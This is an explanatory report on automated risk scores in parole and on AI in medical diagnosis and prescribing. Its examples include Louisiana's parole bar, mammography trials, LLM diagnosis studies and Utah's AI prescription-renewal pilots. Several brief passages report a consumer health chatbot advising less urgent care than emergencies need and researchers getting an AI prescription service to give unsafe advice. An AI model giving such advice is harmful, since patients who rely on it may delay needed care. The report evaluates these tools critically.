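Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, said it would make parole more efficient. He said so many people with no realistic chance were applying that the board could not prioritize the most deserving. But the board's annual reports show that the number of cases it heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. Sheryl Ranatza, who chairs the board, gave public safety as the reason for the reforms.

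A better argument than McMath's is that scores probably predict rearrest better than boards do, and that a board that can make exceptions may make them for prisoners who speak well or have a sympathetic warden. A fixed rule would at least treat Alexander and Allen alike.

However, the evidence for scores supports using them both to release people and to keep them in prison. In Laqueur and Copus's simulation of New York, the board could release many more people without more arrests by following predicted risk. In Louisiana, a score can block release but can't secure it, because a low-risk prisoner still has to win every vote on the panel. A legislator could justify demanding strong evidence before release by arguing that releasing a dangerous person is a worse mistake than holding a harmless one, but that doesn't justify refusing to consider evidence that the score omits.

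The bar may also worsen prisoners' behavior, because they have less reason to behave well or take classes if good conduct cannot lead to a hearing. Alexander said that other prisoners had lost hope and turned to drugs and violence. This is one prisoner's account, and opponents' warnings of more violence and a larger prison population were still predictions when ProPublica reported them. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, suggested that the law might breach the US Constitution's ban on increasing a sentence retroactively.

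### Scores before and after the hearing

Scores can greatly affect a prisoner's life even if a parole board doesn't use them to decide on release. California has three such systems. A 2023 law requires the state to list the automated systems it uses for important decisions about people. Officials reported none the first year, even though the prisons had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The second list, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), contains six systems in use, three of which belong to the corrections department.

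| System | What it produces | What follows | Can staff change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Ratings of needs such as drug treatment | A plan for treatment and training | Yes |
| California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) | A score from 1 to 5 for the risk of a felony arrest within three years of release | Priority for education and job training; a 5 bars the prisoner from community reentry programs and brings stricter parole supervision | Not if the score is automated |
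| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | A recommended response to a parole violation, and a recommendation on whether to end parole | A parole agent's decision | Yes, with reasons |

The CSRA is the closest of the three to TIGER. It uses a person's age, sex and criminal record. The corrections department cannot change an automated score, so anyone who wants to appeal has to write to the county that reported their criminal history. That may help if the record contains a mistake, but it doesn't help someone whose record is correct but misleading.

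A single score can also affect several decisions. The CSRA score helps determine the recommended response when someone violates parole. The recommendation on whether to end parole takes into account both the CSRA score and the person's supervision level. Since a score of 5 leads to stricter supervision, the same criminal record seems to count against the person twice. An agent can override the recommendation but must justify doing so in writing.

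A California bill would have barred state employees from basing a decision solely on an automated system. It died in the legislature in May 2026, KPBS reports.

Michigan plans to use a new system to decide how securely to hold each prisoner. The corrections department announced that it will test the system at selected men's prisons from 1 December 2026 (reprinted in Mathews, 2026, *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*). The department developed it with Recidiviz, a nonprofit that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states. Unlike TIGER, the system will use up-to-date information, so a prisoner's recent behaviour could change the result. FOX 2's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence* calls the system artificial intelligence, though the announcement does not use the term.

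The department expects the system to predict violence about 30% more accurately than the current one. It is hard to tell whether that is a large improvement without knowing how accurate the current system is or how the department measures accuracy. The security level also matters for parole, at least indirectly, because prisoners at lower levels may have more access to job training and higher education, which a board may want to see completed.

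Prisons outside the United States also use scores. In 2009, Catalonia introduced RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending. Prison staff consider the ratings when they make recommendations about temporary leave and conditional release. In England and Wales, prison and probation staff assess offenders using OASys, and the results inform reports to the Parole Board. Both systems are closer to Pennsylvania's forecasts than to Louisiana's bar, since people still decide whether to release prisoners.

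### What former prisoners asked for

Officials and researchers designed all these systems, mostly to answer officials' questions. Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026), in *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*, asked 31 men who had been through parole in California what they would want instead. The men had typically served about 17 years and had two parole hearings. They answered ten open questions by mail so that they could take their time over painful memories. One of the study's researchers had spent more than 25 years in California's prisons.

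Many of the men's complaints were about human judgement. Some said commissioners expected Hispanic prisoners to sound uneducated, and treated those who spoke well as manipulative. A prisoner who did sound uneducated could seem not to have changed. Official guidance was scarce, so prisoners read transcripts of old hearings and questioned people who had just had one. They also compiled profiles of individual commissioners, listing their usual questions and pet peeves.

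The men mostly asked for help with preparing their case:

- an app to collect certificates and other proof of progress, arranged under the criteria that the board uses
- practice questions and mock hearings, to learn how commissioners think
- plain explanations of terms such as "insight", which the board expects prisoners to show into their crimes
- guides, forms and sample letters in Spanish for relatives, who often do much of the work
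- a list of employers willing to hire people with criminal records.

Some of them would welcome an AI assessment of whether a prisoner was ready for release. One imagined that a commissioner who disagreed with it would have to "clearly articulate why". Hawaii's law is somewhat similar, because it requires the board to justify refusing a low-risk prisoner. The assessment they imagined is almost the reverse of TIGER, because it would take into account what a prisoner had done in prison and could only help him.

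The 31 men surveyed do not represent everyone who applies for parole. All came from one state, most were Hispanic, and Savage and colleagues found them through reentry organisations and personal referrals, which may have favoured people with more support. All had eventually been released, whereas people whom the board keeps refusing might care less about preparing for a hearing and more about challenging the decision. The survey also asked specifically about preparing for parole, so it is unsurprising that the men described preparation tools rather than, say, ways to detect biased commissioners.

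The tools might also become less useful as more people used them. If an app taught every applicant how to talk about insight, commissioners would learn less from what applicants said about it, and might start to penalise those who didn't use the expected words. Savage and colleagues recognise this danger. They also think prisons might refuse to allow such software, or see it as a way to manipulate the board, so they suggest building it for prisoners' families, who could pass on the advice in letters, calls and visits.

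## Do machines diagnose better than doctors?

There is good evidence that radiologists find more breast cancers with AI than without it. LLMs often diagnose written cases more accurately than doctors do, but nobody has shown that they diagnose ordinary patients better. Researchers can test diagnosis more thoroughly than parole decisions, because they can follow the people a screening programme clears and see who falls ill.

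### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) in Sweden's screening programme. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

The AI, a commercial program called Transpara 1.7, scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists detect cancers. But it never cleared or recalled a woman by itself, so MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it.

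*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, puts the reduction in reading work at 44%. The trial mainly tested whether screening missed more cancers as a result. Researchers counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

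| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20% compared with standard reading. It narrowly succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. The cancer news site ecancer reported that AI reduces interval cancer diagnoses by 12%, but the trial did not establish this. It did show that a screening programme can cut its reading work by almost half without a large increase in missed cancers.

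Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from additional cancers that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers in the first two rows. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Even if interval cancers had not fallen at all, sensitivity would have risen to about 78%. Some of the additional cancers would have grown and become harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them is overdiagnosis and leads to needless treatment.

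The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were invasive, small and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but some small tumours are harmless. Another hint of a benefit is that Gommers and colleagues counted 38 interval cancers that were larger than two centimetres or more advanced in the AI group, against 48 in the other group. They describe this difference but do not present it as a tested result.

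### Breast screening in Germany

Germany's PRAIM study was much larger than MASAI but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose whether to use a program called Vara MG. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of them used it. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the program's developer.

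Vara MG tagged the least suspicious examinations, a little over half of them, as "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked and a prompt to reconsider.

With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests. These figures are adjusted, and the unadjusted ones were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists used Vara MG for the examinations it had tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, so the group without AI contained more suspicious examinations. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and changed their analysis to correct for it. Several other ways of correcting for it gave similar results, and MASAI also found an increase, so there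 probably was a benefit, though its exact size is less certain.

The safety net gives more direct evidence. It appeared for 2,233 examinations that a radiologist had judged clear. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women examined in those cases had cancer. But radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the program had tagged as normal.

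Overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. About 60% of the additional cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers was smaller and could have been due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues had no interval cancer data, which take two or three years to collect.

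They also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had looked at the examinations tagged as normal. Reading work would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and the detection rate would still have been about 17% higher than without AI. This is the closest either study comes to delegating the decision, but it is a calculation from past cases. It accounts for the 20 cancers that radiologists would no longer have found, but not for any that both the program and the radiologists missed.

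### Screening the retina without a doctor

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, gives results without a doctor. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led to its authorisation. The trial included 900 people with diabetes and no known history of diabetic eye disease, at ten primary care sites. Existing staff photographed participants' retinas after four hours of training.

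The trial compared the program's results with those of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin. The centre used better photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina, and a scan that measures swelling. Among the 819 people with usable results, the program did as follows.

| | Disease, according to the reading centre | No disease, or only mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Program detected disease | 173 | 65 |
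| Program did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the program's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. About one in 23 people it cleared had disease that needed attention. The program found all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, so the people it missed were mostly in less immediate danger.

The trial cannot show whether the program is better than doctors, because no doctors took part in the comparison. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same kind of standard, but those doctors saw different patients. For many people the realistic alternative to the program is no examination, since fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as they should.

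The program also tests for only one disease. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program gave six of them a negative result. An eye doctor might have noticed the sign while looking for something else. So a program can do its own task well and still be a poor substitute for an eye examination.

### LLMs and the hardest cases

Most comparisons between LLMs and doctors use written cases. A common source is the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which regularly publishes difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes them as diagnostic puzzles that end in a definite answer, confirmed by pathology.

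Microsoft's researchers turned 304 of these puzzles into a test in which the doctor or program has to ask for the facts. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explain how it works:

1. The doctor or program reads two or three sentences about the patient.
2. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.
3. An LLM with the full case file supplies only the facts requested. If the file doesn't include a test, the LLM invents a plausible result.
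4. Another LLM compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and software adds up the cost of the tests and visits.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single LLM play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks for consistency.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
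|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

One case shows how MAI-DxO's panel can save money. A man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 on its own treated a reaction to antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered tests including a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO's early questions included whether he had swallowed any sanitiser, and it reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

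The gap between 20% and 80% is weaker evidence about doctors' ability than it seems. The 21 doctors were all generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. They also could not use search engines, reference works or LLMs, partly because the answers were online. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether it would be fairer to compare the AI with a whole hospital team.

The test also includes no healthy patients, so it cannot measure false alarms. A program that suspected a brain tumour in far too many people with headaches would get credit for the tumours it found and no penalty for the unnecessary scans.

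### Emergency records

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used real patients' records as well as puzzles. They chose 76 cases at random from the emergency department of a Boston hospital and gave the records to OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors. Two other doctors then graded the diagnoses without knowing their source. These are the shares of cases in which the list of possible diagnoses contained the right one or something very close.

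| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in the emergency department | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to hospital | 82% | 79% | 70% |

Using the records available when patients arrived, o1 diagnosed 51 of the 76 correctly, compared with 42 and 38 for the two doctors. This is more convincing than a better score on published puzzles, because nobody had selected or tidied up the records to make a good teaching case. But the comparison involved only two doctors, who worked from the records and could not see how ill the patients looked or hear their breathing. All 76 patients seem to have been admitted, so the test doesn't show how well o1 would recognise people who could safely go home.

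A correct diagnosis is also only part of emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency doctors mostly have to decide which patients are most urgent, where each should go and what to do immediately. Brodeur told eWeek, in *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model might rank the right diagnosis first but also recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

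The study's other experiments used written cases and an earlier version of the model, o1-preview. On five cases about how to manage a patient, it scored a median of 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using their normal resources. On six diagnostic cases, it scored 97% and doctors scored 74%, but with so few cases the difference could have been due to chance. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 on the same six cases scored 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diseases that should not be missed.

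The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), made a stronger claim, reporting "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The published paper's title no longer includes "superhuman", which is sensible given the results on dangerous diseases.

Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reports a similar weakness in a study of 21 LLMs. All of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they often failed to list the possible diagnoses well or to choose the right steps for narrowing the list. Doctors need both skills when the diagnosis is not yet obvious.

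### LLMs with real patients

Google's AMIE is an LLM system that interviews patients by text. In earlier studies, actors played the patients, and AMIE's diagnoses were as good as those of primary care doctors, or better in some respects. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half of the study and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the second half.

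Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a doctor watched the conversation and could stop it. The patient's own doctor received the transcript, which included AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's answers reviewed the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis.

AMIE did not examine any of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, but its first suggested diagnosis was right for 56% of them, and its full list included the right diagnosis for 90%. Other doctors, who did not know which plans came from AMIE, rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as those of the patients' doctors. They found the human doctors' plans more practical and better value for money.

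The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. The comparison of diagnoses is also not independent, because the patients' doctors could read AMIE's list before making their own. Doctors who had read the transcript said in 57% of their surveys that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. In many of these cases the reference was the judgement of a doctor who might have read AMIE's suggestions, and AMIE's diagnosis was counted as correct if it matched that judgement.

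The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation. On three occasions they added something, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care. The lack of serious incidents is reassuring, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant women, people with mental health complaints, and anyone without a computer.

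The largest study of an LLM in routine care, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), compared clinicians with and without an assistant based on GPT-4o over 39,849 visits at 15 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The clinicians made every decision, but the assistant checked their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a likely serious mistake.

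Independent doctors graded a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. This is better evidence of practical value than any puzzle score, since it concerns ordinary illnesses in busy clinics. However, the graders saw the notes but not the patients, so the assistant could have made care look better than it was by prompting clinicians to write fuller notes. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, was a partner in the research.

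### Patients who ask a chatbot

At Penda, a trained clinician wrote the notes that the LLM read, but people who consult a chatbot at home have to decide for themselves what to mention. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would.

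When the researchers gave the LLMs the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, and were no better than the control group at naming conditions or choosing what to do. Users often left out important symptoms and did not reliably pick the right condition when an LLM offered several possibilities. Tests in which another LLM played the patient failed to predict these problems, which is a reason for caution about any result that depends on simulated patients.

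The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a test of a product released in 2026 also had worrying results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 written cases, varying details such as the patient's sex and what relatives said about the symptoms. The service recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of its answers about emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than doctors thought necessary. For example, in some cases involving a dangerous complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

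These were also written cases, so they share some of the faults of the tests that favour LLMs. A real user might have added details or asked again as the symptoms got worse. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a chatbot by its average accuracy. A service could handle coughs and rashes well thousands of times a day and still give fatal advice to someone with an unusual emergency.

### The sepsis alarm

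A tool with good published accuracy can also perform badly in the hospital that buys it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies patient record software to many American hospitals, built a sepsis warning model into that software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

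Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It still raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

A later study at the same hospital, by Kamran and colleagues (2024), suggested one reason. When they counted only the scores from before doctors had begun to test or treat for sepsis, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Once doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and drugs, and a model that uses the patient's record can then predict sepsis from those orders. Such a model looks accurate in a study of past records but gives doctors no useful warning.

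Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore don't describe the current model, but they show why a hospital should test a tool on its own patients and check that its warnings come early enough to affect treatment.

### Why good scores don't always carry over

By the time a case is written up, doctors have decided which symptoms to record, which tests to order and which details to leave out, often after working out what was wrong. If a written case mentions that the patient recently cleaned out a barn, the barn is probably important. A real patient may mention a barn, a new cat and a holiday abroad, or none of them. This selection also affects o1's emergency department results to some extent, because by the time of admission it was reading what the emergency doctors had found.

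Accuracy can also fall when a tool is used on new patients or equipment. A program almost identical to IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the clinic staff, who took worse photographs than experienced photographers would have, and partly to the trial enrolling people before anyone knew whether they had the disease. They add that the experts who set the laboratory standard saw only the images given to the program, so they could not catch disease that the images did not show. A program for the same disease had a similar problem in the Indian clinics with poor cameras.

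The software also changes. Vara MG went through ten updates during PRAIM. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared Transpara 1.7, the version in MASAI, with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. But the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, so an update can look like progress without helping with the cancers that radiologists miss.

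Finally, the reference diagnosis may be wrong. Suppose experts supply the answers for 100 cases and get ten wrong. A machine that diagnosed all 100 patients correctly would score 90%, while one that matched every expert answer, including the mistakes, would score 100%. Grading can also be uncertain. In the emergency department study, the two doctors who graded the answers gave the same score only 54% of the time, although many of their disagreements may have been small.

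When doctors can take a biopsy, it removes most of this uncertainty. Many complaints, though, clear up before anyone finds the cause. For these, researchers could test the machine without agreeing on what each patient had, by randomly assigning patients to care with or without it and comparing how many get worse, return to hospital or die.

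## Where may a machine diagnose or prescribe without a doctor?

Regulators let a few programs diagnose a single condition from medical images without a doctor, and Utah is testing programs that renew or write prescriptions. Neither the FDA nor any US state licensing board lets an AI practise medicine with full autonomy, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. In Utah's trials, doctors at first approve every prescription before it goes out, then check fewer as a trial progresses.

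### Diagnosis from images

The FDA authorised the retinal program IDx-DR in 2018 and has since cleared two competitors for diabetic eye disease, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In Europe, the program ChestLink has been certified since 2022 to report on chest X-rays that show nothing abnormal. It leaves all other X-rays to a radiologist.

Like IDx-DR, the other three programs can settle a case without a specialist only when they find nothing that needs attention, so the main danger is missed disease. Each program is also limited to one question about one kind of image, so people can measure how often it misses disease before relying on it.

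Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, may soon pay for such software differently. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal to create a payment category for software that provides a clinical service. The category would cover 21 billing codes from 2027, including retinal AI for diabetic eye disease. The law firm warns that paying for each use could increase spending without a clear link to patients' health, because each extra run of the software costs almost nothing.

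### When the FDA treats software as a device

Much medical software doesn't need the FDA's permission. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance to let AI tools assist doctors with less oversight. Hashem Zikry, an emergency doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains in the Los Angeles Times that the FDA does not regulate a program as a medical device if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation. His example is software that warns a doctor about a dangerous drug interaction before she signs a prescription.

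The exemption depends on both the advice and who receives it. A program might alert a doctor that a patient's two drugs interact, and show her the drugs' labels and the patient's kidney results. She can check these and disagree. If the same program instructed the patient directly to stop taking one of the drugs, it would fall outside the exemption. So would software that makes recommendations in time-critical situations. A 2016 federal law also excludes programs that analyse medical images from the exemption, so the retinal programs needed authorisation.

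It is less clear what counts as "the basis" for an LLM's recommendation, because the reasons it gives may not describe how it reached its answer. A doctor can still check whether the facts and guidelines it cites support the recommendation. That check seems enough for a drug interaction, but it would be much less useful for a diagnosis that depended on weighing 30 vague symptoms.

Zikry notes that the government has not said how it will treat AI that talks to patients without a doctor, though such AI presumably needs full FDA review. He concludes that the most autonomous clinical AI is the least regulated, which may be true of chatbots in practice but isn't true of the retinal programs.

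### Utah's automated renewals

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend particular state rules for a company. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry. Its first agreement to let AI renew prescriptions was with Doctronic, a health technology startup. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The agreement lasts 12 months, and Doctronic may request one extension of up to another 12.

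The state promised not to take action against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, or against doctors merely for being the named prescriber. But it cannot waive federal law. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that federal law also does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

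A renewal works like this:

1. The patient creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The program checks the photograph against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.
3. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
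4. It sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy, or refers the case to a doctor.

The program cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore.

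#### Which drugs

The original list had 192 entries, ranging from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, contraceptives, asthma inhalers and blood thinners. It left out controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics.

The state says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but this seems inconsistent with the list's contents. For example, the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says recent kidney tests are relevant to renewing it.

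#### How long doctors check

For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, so at least nine in ten get no review by a doctor unless someone raises a concern.

Other accounts describe different stages. Dinsmore says doctors check the first 250 renewals *for each class of drug*, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the second phase will sample 10% of cases. The office can amend the plan in writing, which may explain the differences.

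The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't set the rate required to move to the next phase. The first phase is also too small to rule out rare dangerous renewals. Even if doctors found none among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

#### Who carries insurance

The agreement does not require Doctronic to have malpractice insurance, though Medical Economics (2026) reports that the company obtained it. Doctronic must cover any claims against the state agencies that arise from the trial, and injured patients keep their right to sue.

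Doctronic's terms of service, however, said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its memorandum, the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement.

#### What the results show

Before the trial, Doctronic gave the state a study of 500 urgent care consultations by video or phone. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of them, and Deseret News (2026) repeated the company's 99% figure when the state announced the trial. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study, which tested the treatment of new complaints rather than the renewal of existing prescriptions.

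Results from the trial's first five months came out in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When it did not recommend renewal, doctors agreed 69% of the time and thought it too cautious in the rest. Fierce Healthcare reported these percentages, which work out as follows for every 100 requests.

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor would not renew yet |
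|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| AI did not recommend renewal | 9 | 19 |

The right-hand column matters most for safety. Doctors wanted to hold back about 25 of every 100 requests, and the AI would have let through six of those, or roughly one in four, which looks much worse than 91% agreement.

It may make the AI look worse than it is, because these doctors had asked for more information rather than refused, and a second doctor usually thought the request unnecessary. Doctronic reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals, but this is a lenient measure because one approval was enough. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

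About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the worst disagreements between the AI and its doctors carried a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the program benefited patients. The trial was still in its first phase after seven months, so these results come from a period when doctors could stop the AI's recommendations. Researchers have also got an AI prescription service to give unsafe advice.

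#### What doctors object to

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. They had learned of it only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

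The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it did not address the later phases, which the American College of Physicians objects to most. The college argues that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone, and that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

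Some signs of trouble don't come up in a text conversation. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's AI, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A prescription may also still look active in Surescripts even if a doctor told the patient last month to stop taking the drug. The patient's full medical record would probably show the change, along with recent test results.

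In its memorandum of 6 May, the office considered making access to that record compulsory. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note why if they decline both. It argued that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills based on dispensing records alone, and that doctors often approve renewals in batches with little individual review.

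This is a fair warning against comparing the AI with an ideal doctor. But an emergency refill is a stopgap until the patient can reach a doctor, while Doctronic's renewal replaces the doctor's decision. The office conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the trial covers.

The office did accept some of the doctors' concerns about particular drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and requiring questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners. Patients on those blood thinners would also need up-to-date laboratory results and regular visits to a doctor. The state eventually dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), and has set up a joint working group with the board.

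### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah announced three more trials. August AI will renew prescriptions, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will use a questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems, and will draft exercises for them to do at home. Nolla Health goes furthest with drugs, because its app can write a *first* prescription for acne.

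Nolla's app scores the severity of a patient's acne from photographs of the face, then uses the score and the patient's medical history to choose from eight creams and gels. No clinician writes the prescription, but it carries a clinician's name. For the first 100 patients, a doctor reviews each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, doctors review prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out. After that, doctors check at least 10% each month.

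Nolla's agreement sets a stricter condition than Doctronic's for reducing doctors' checks. The AI must match the reviewing doctors' prescribing decisions at least 95% of the time and never miss a case in which the patient should not have the drug, Holland & Knight reports. Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its trial, and the board will choose a doctor to oversee the reviews.

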